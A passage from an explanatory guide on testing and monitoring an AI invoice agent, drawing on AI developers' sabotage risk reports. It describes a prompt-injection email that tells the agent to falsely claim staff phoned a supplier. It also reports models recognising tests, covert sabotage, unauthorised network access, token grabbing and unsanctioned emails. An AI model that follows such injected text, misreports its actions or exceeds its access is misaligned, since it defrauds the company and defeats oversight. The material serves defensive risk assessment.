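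The table applies the rule to step 6. The "separate record" is a note of the account number staff confirmed by phone. The invoice agent cannot edit this note.

| Checker | Would a forged email mislead both? | Would they share the model's errors? | Parties, including the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin reading the same email | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Different model reading the same email | Yes | Sometimes | 1 |
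| Twin reading the separate record | No | Yes | 1 |
| Different model reading the separate record | No | Sometimes | 2, if it catches the agent's own errors in tests |
| Fixed rule using the separate record | No | No | 2 |
| Person who phones the supplier | No | Rarely | 2, if there are few enough calls to make properly |

A checker is still useful when the count is one, since even the twin stopped 40 of 100 errors, but the company shouldn't rely on that checker as its only protection against a serious loss. Products from different vendors may run on the same underlying model, so the company should ask which model each one uses before counting them separately.

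## Testing the threat model and keeping it current

The invoice tree depends on guesses about how the agent, the checker and the finance officer will behave. The company can test some of these guesses in a simulation before the agent handles real money, and check others against its records afterwards.

### Turning a branch into a test

Once the payment software copies account numbers automatically, small invoices have one minimal cut set left, in which the agent puts wrong bank details in a change request (a1) and the checker passes them (c1). A forged email could start this by asking the company to use a new account for a real supplier and including a hidden instruction for the agent to record that staff have already confirmed the change by phone.

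To test this, the company builds a copy of the workflow with invented suppliers. The agent gets the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and stored notes it will have in real use. A dummy bank records payment orders without sending money. Staff then put the forged email in the mailbox among ordinary invoices, let the agent work, reset everything and repeat.

Testers should decide what counts as a failure before the first run. The agent can't tell whether a plausible request is genuine, so submitting one is not a failure. The agent does fail if it claims that someone phoned the supplier when the call log shows no call. Software can check for this by comparing the request with the log, without relying on the agent's account of what it did.

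Some criteria need judgement, such as whether a message to the checker was misleading. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a judge to sort transcripts into categories, and they note that their error bars don't include the judge's mistakes. A person should therefore read a sample of the transcripts, including some that the judge passed.

The company also needs control runs with a genuine request and no hidden line. If the agent invents phone calls in these runs too, prompt injection is not the cause. Control runs also reveal whether an agent passes the test only because it never submits any changes.

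### How many clean runs are enough

Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times per scenario and gave 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way of showing which underlying rates fit a small sample. With no failures in n runs, the upper end of the interval is:

3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

The 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. For 20 runs with no failures, the upper limit is 3.84 ÷ 23.84, or about 16%. An agent that fails 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. One failure in 20 gives an interval from about 1% to 24%, so a model with one failure may be no worse than a model with none.

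Small tests are much better at finding common failures than at ruling out rare ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The Wilson interval for the failure rate is 11% to 35%, and even 11% would be alarming.

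Rare failures take far more runs. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean runs in a row is:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

About 3,000 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. (The Wilson formula gives about 3,800 because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.) A single failure raises the requirement from 3,000 runs to about 4,700.

At 100,000 invoices a year, a rate of 0.1% still means 100 wrong payments. To show that the agent makes no more than one a year on average, the company would need about 300,000 runs without a wrong payment, or three years' worth of invoices.

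This calculation suits errors that can happen with any invoice, such as selecting the wrong supplier. For prompt injection, the company should count only the emails that contain an injection. If it receives 50 a year, even a 16% failure rate would cause only eight failures. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each email has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 200 has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

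Repeating one email 3,000 times mostly measures the response to that email. Suppose the company writes 300 different emails and runs each ten times, and the correlation between runs of the same email is 0.5. The formula for correlated AI judges applies here as well:

3,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 545

The 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 545 independent ones, which is enough to rule out only rates above about 0.55%. Writing new emails would help more than rerunning the same ones.

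At least some of the tests should run the agent and the checker together, although testing them separately seems to take less work. About 300 runs without an error put the agent's error rate below 1%, and 30 reviews without a miss put the checker's miss rate below 10%. If the two fail independently, wrong details get past both in less than 0.1% of cases. But if the agent made no errors in 300 runs, staff have to invent some to show the checker, and invented errors are a poor test of a checker that is the agent's twin.

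Removing a rare error is often easier than measuring its frequency. If the payment software takes the supplier from the purchase order, staff can test that rule with a few dozen cases, because ordinary software treats the same input the same way every time.

### When the agent suspects a test

These figures assume that the agent behaves in the simulation as it would at work. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, only 300 of the 3,000 clean runs are evidence about real work, and they rule out only rates above 1%.

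In 5 of 20 runs of Lynch and colleagues' pipeline scenario, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that it might be in a test, while models from other developers did so in at most two. These are minimum figures, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes such suspicion as having a moderate effect on Claude Opus 4.6, mainly on its willingness to go along with misuse. Anthropic argued that this effect had not hidden important problems, partly because it had also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in real pilot use.

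An agent that thinks it is in a test does not always behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A company therefore can't dismiss a bad test result on the grounds that the agent thought it was in a test. It also needs to make sure its test copy of the workflow can't reach the real bank, register or email system.

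An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters more for some branches than for others. An agent that confuses two similar supplier names will probably do so either way, but one that would sabotage payments to pursue its own aim has a reason to behave while it thinks someone is watching.

For those branches, the company can put test emails in the live mailbox, so the agent has no artificial environment to notice. The emails ask to change the bank account on a supplier entry. The company owns both the current account and the requested one, so it gets back any misdirected money. Someone outside the finance team should know about each test and remove the entry afterwards.

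### Can a test find an agentic insider at all?

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers 116 papers, Chu (2026) claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". Chu emphasises that agents can do harm by combining actions that are each authorised. The cause may be a false memory from weeks earlier, or there may be no single event that counts as an attack.

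If the term covers only behaviour that first arises in use, the claim is true by definition. A test in March can't detect the effect of a note the agent writes in June, just as a job interview can't detect dishonesty that an employee develops three years later. This is a good reason to keep watching the agent, but it doesn't show that testing is useless.

Testing can reveal insider threats if the term covers any agent that misuses its legitimate access. Lynch and colleagues found covert sabotage by an agent with ordinary permissions in a simulation. Harm from a combination of authorised actions is also testable, as long as the test criterion concerns the outcome. For example, checking where the money went will reveal a split payment that a check for forbidden actions would miss.

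Chu's narrower and more useful finding is that none of the benchmarks in the survey tests threats that build up over several sessions or wait for a trigger. This shows that researchers have neglected such tests, but it doesn't show that the tests are impossible. The invented company could have the agent process 500 simulated invoices with the same memory, plant a false note near the start and check how the agent handles the last invoices. Chu sorted all the papers alone. The search stopped in April 2026, so newer benchmarks may already include similar tests.

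No set of tests can rule out an agentic insider, because a model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase will pass every test that omits the phrase.

### Comparing the records with the diagram

Once the agent is at work, the company can check whether the process still runs as drawn. This is called conformance checking, a technique from process mining, the study of business processes through the records their software keeps. Conformance-checking software needs a log that records each event's time, activity, performer and case number, such as an invoice number. For each case, it finds the complete path through the diagram that best fits the log, then reports logged events that don't fit the path and steps on the path that are missing from the log.

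Suppose the company believes that it has removed the agent's permission to edit the supplier register. One small invoice leaves this log:

| Time | Logged event | Performer | Place in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Create invoice record | AI agent | Step 1 |
| 09:03 | Record match with purchase order | AI agent | Step 2 |
| 09:04 | Edit bank details in register | AI agent | None |
| 09:05 | Prepare payment of €4,000 | AI agent | Step 4 |
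| 09:06 | Release payment | Bank system | Step 7 |

Four of the five events follow the normal path for a small invoice. The edit at 09:04 doesn't match any step in the process diagram, because the agent should submit a change request and the checker should update the register. The log shows that the agent still has permission to edit the register directly.

The company could easily miss this if it grouped events only by invoice. An edit the previous afternoon would include a supplier number but no invoice number, so the invoice's log would look normal. It is worth running the check again with the events grouped by supplier.

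A mismatch does not prove misuse. The nurses who signed treatment plans without verifying measurements were working around a fault in the process. Sometimes the company should correct the diagram, and sometimes it should change the process or the permissions.

The method is much weaker when every logged action is permitted. If the agent submits a change request with a fraudster's account number and a false note, and the checker accepts it, the log shows steps 3 and 6 in the right order. The Swiss test-centre worker's false certificates would have passed the same way.

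Rules about the data, such as the comparison with the call log from the simulation, can catch some of these cases. Limits on volume help too. Almost 2,500 certificates in seven meetings is about 350 per meeting, which should have looked strange for one member of staff.

Omissions can also escape the check, because an email the agent wrongly ignored looks the same as one that needed no action. Staff could read a random sample of emails that led to no logged step.

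All of this depends on complete logs that the agent cannot write itself. Anthropic found the first three of its cybersecurity incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought Claude could have had internet access. While preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that it had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million to Claude for review and found no further cases as serious. The first search missed the fourth incident because it left out some of the records, so a company should check which systems its logs cover before it trusts a search that finds nothing.

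### How Anthropic models its own AI as an insider

AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale, because their models write much of their code and help with their research. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The February 2026 *Risk Report* gave the same rating to the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic used heavily for its own work, sometimes without a human operator.

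The February analysis begins with harmful outcomes, as a fault tree does. It lists eight pathways, including planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, deliberately doing poor safety research, and distorting decisions inside a government. Its definition of sabotage covers both inadvertent harm and harm a model causes in pursuit of a dangerous goal.

The argument that the risk is very low rests on four claims:

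- Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across situations.
- Tests, examination of the model's internal workings and monitoring of real use found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from these checks.
- Opus 4.6 has a limited ability to reason without leaving visible traces and to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would struggle to get past security and monitoring.

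Anthropic treats none of the first three as sufficient alone. Together they offer less protection than three independent safeguards would, because a more capable model would weaken at least the last two at once, which makes greater capability a shared event in the terms of the invoice tree.

Some of the supporting evidence has a similar weakness. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the training environments for whether they rewarded seeking power. None scored above 18 out of 100, apart from a few where the rating failed to run. Opus 4.5 is the immediate predecessor of the model being assessed, so the two may overlook the same things.

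Anthropic is less confident about dangerous goals that appear only in particular situations. It knows of no way to rule them out fully, and the report assumes that its tests may have missed rare forms. The invented company faces the same limit, though Anthropic has far more tests and far more access to the model.

The ratings also concern catastrophes, so other companies can't adopt them unchanged. In pilot use inside Anthropic, Opus 4.6 aggressively acquired authentication tokens and, in rare cases, sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. Anthropic judged such overeagerness unlikely to contribute to any of its eight pathways. But at PocketOS, a smaller company, a single misused token was enough to delete the live database.

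By August, the rating for risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) now makes eight claims, including that the threat modelling itself is sufficient. It also lists reasons the assessment could be wrong: models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, their abilities may change suddenly with scale, and they may recognise tests more often than expected.

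Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed these arguments for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

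The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. This makes METR's direct criticism of Anthropic more credible.

A rating that depends on limited capabilities can go out of date quickly. In November, METR published a separate review of Anthropic's August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low for the models of 15 July, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

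### When to reopen the analysis

Anthropic's February report relies partly on experience with Opus 4.5, which was similar to the newer model in training and ability and had shown no serious warning signs in wide use. Anthropic says this argument can't show that all its future models are safe. A company that buys its agent from a developer has even less basis for such an argument, because it may not know how the new version differs from the old one.

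A new model reopens the analysis even though the box on the diagram still has the same label. So do changes to what the agent can read or do:

| Change | What to look at again |
|---|---|
| New model version | All scenario tests, and whether the agent and an AI checker now share a model |
| New tool | The permissions table, the six questions for each step that can use the tool, and the cut sets |
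| New data source | Who can write to it, and whether hidden instructions there affect the agent |
| New permission, or a credential within the agent's reach | Which events in the tree it makes possible or more likely |
| New instructions, or a longer-lasting memory | Tests that start with old notes, and who can change the instructions |
| Change of staff or holiday cover | How many separate parties must fail |
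| Incident or unexplained log event | The affected branch, and older logs for the same pattern |

The company can rerun the simulation and its test emails before every model change, adding new emails to check for new mistakes as well as old ones. If someone adds a tool that reads exchange rates, a short review of one row may be enough, but a tool that runs database commands could change every branch.

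Changes can also happen without the organisation deciding to make them. A software supplier may update the model behind a product, or an employee may leave a password in a shared folder. The threat model should therefore include a date and an expiry date as well as a list of triggers. Anthropic expects to publish its risk reports every three to six months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside four developers, limits its assessment to a single month.

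The cybersecurity incidents show how much an unnoticed change in access can matter. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes them to poor operational security and to two tendencies in its models that it had described in earlier documents, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the four cases with the evaluation partner, the designers wrongly believed that the models had no route to the internet. If the invented company automatically compared the agent's actual access with the permissions table every day, it could notice such an error before the agent makes use of it.
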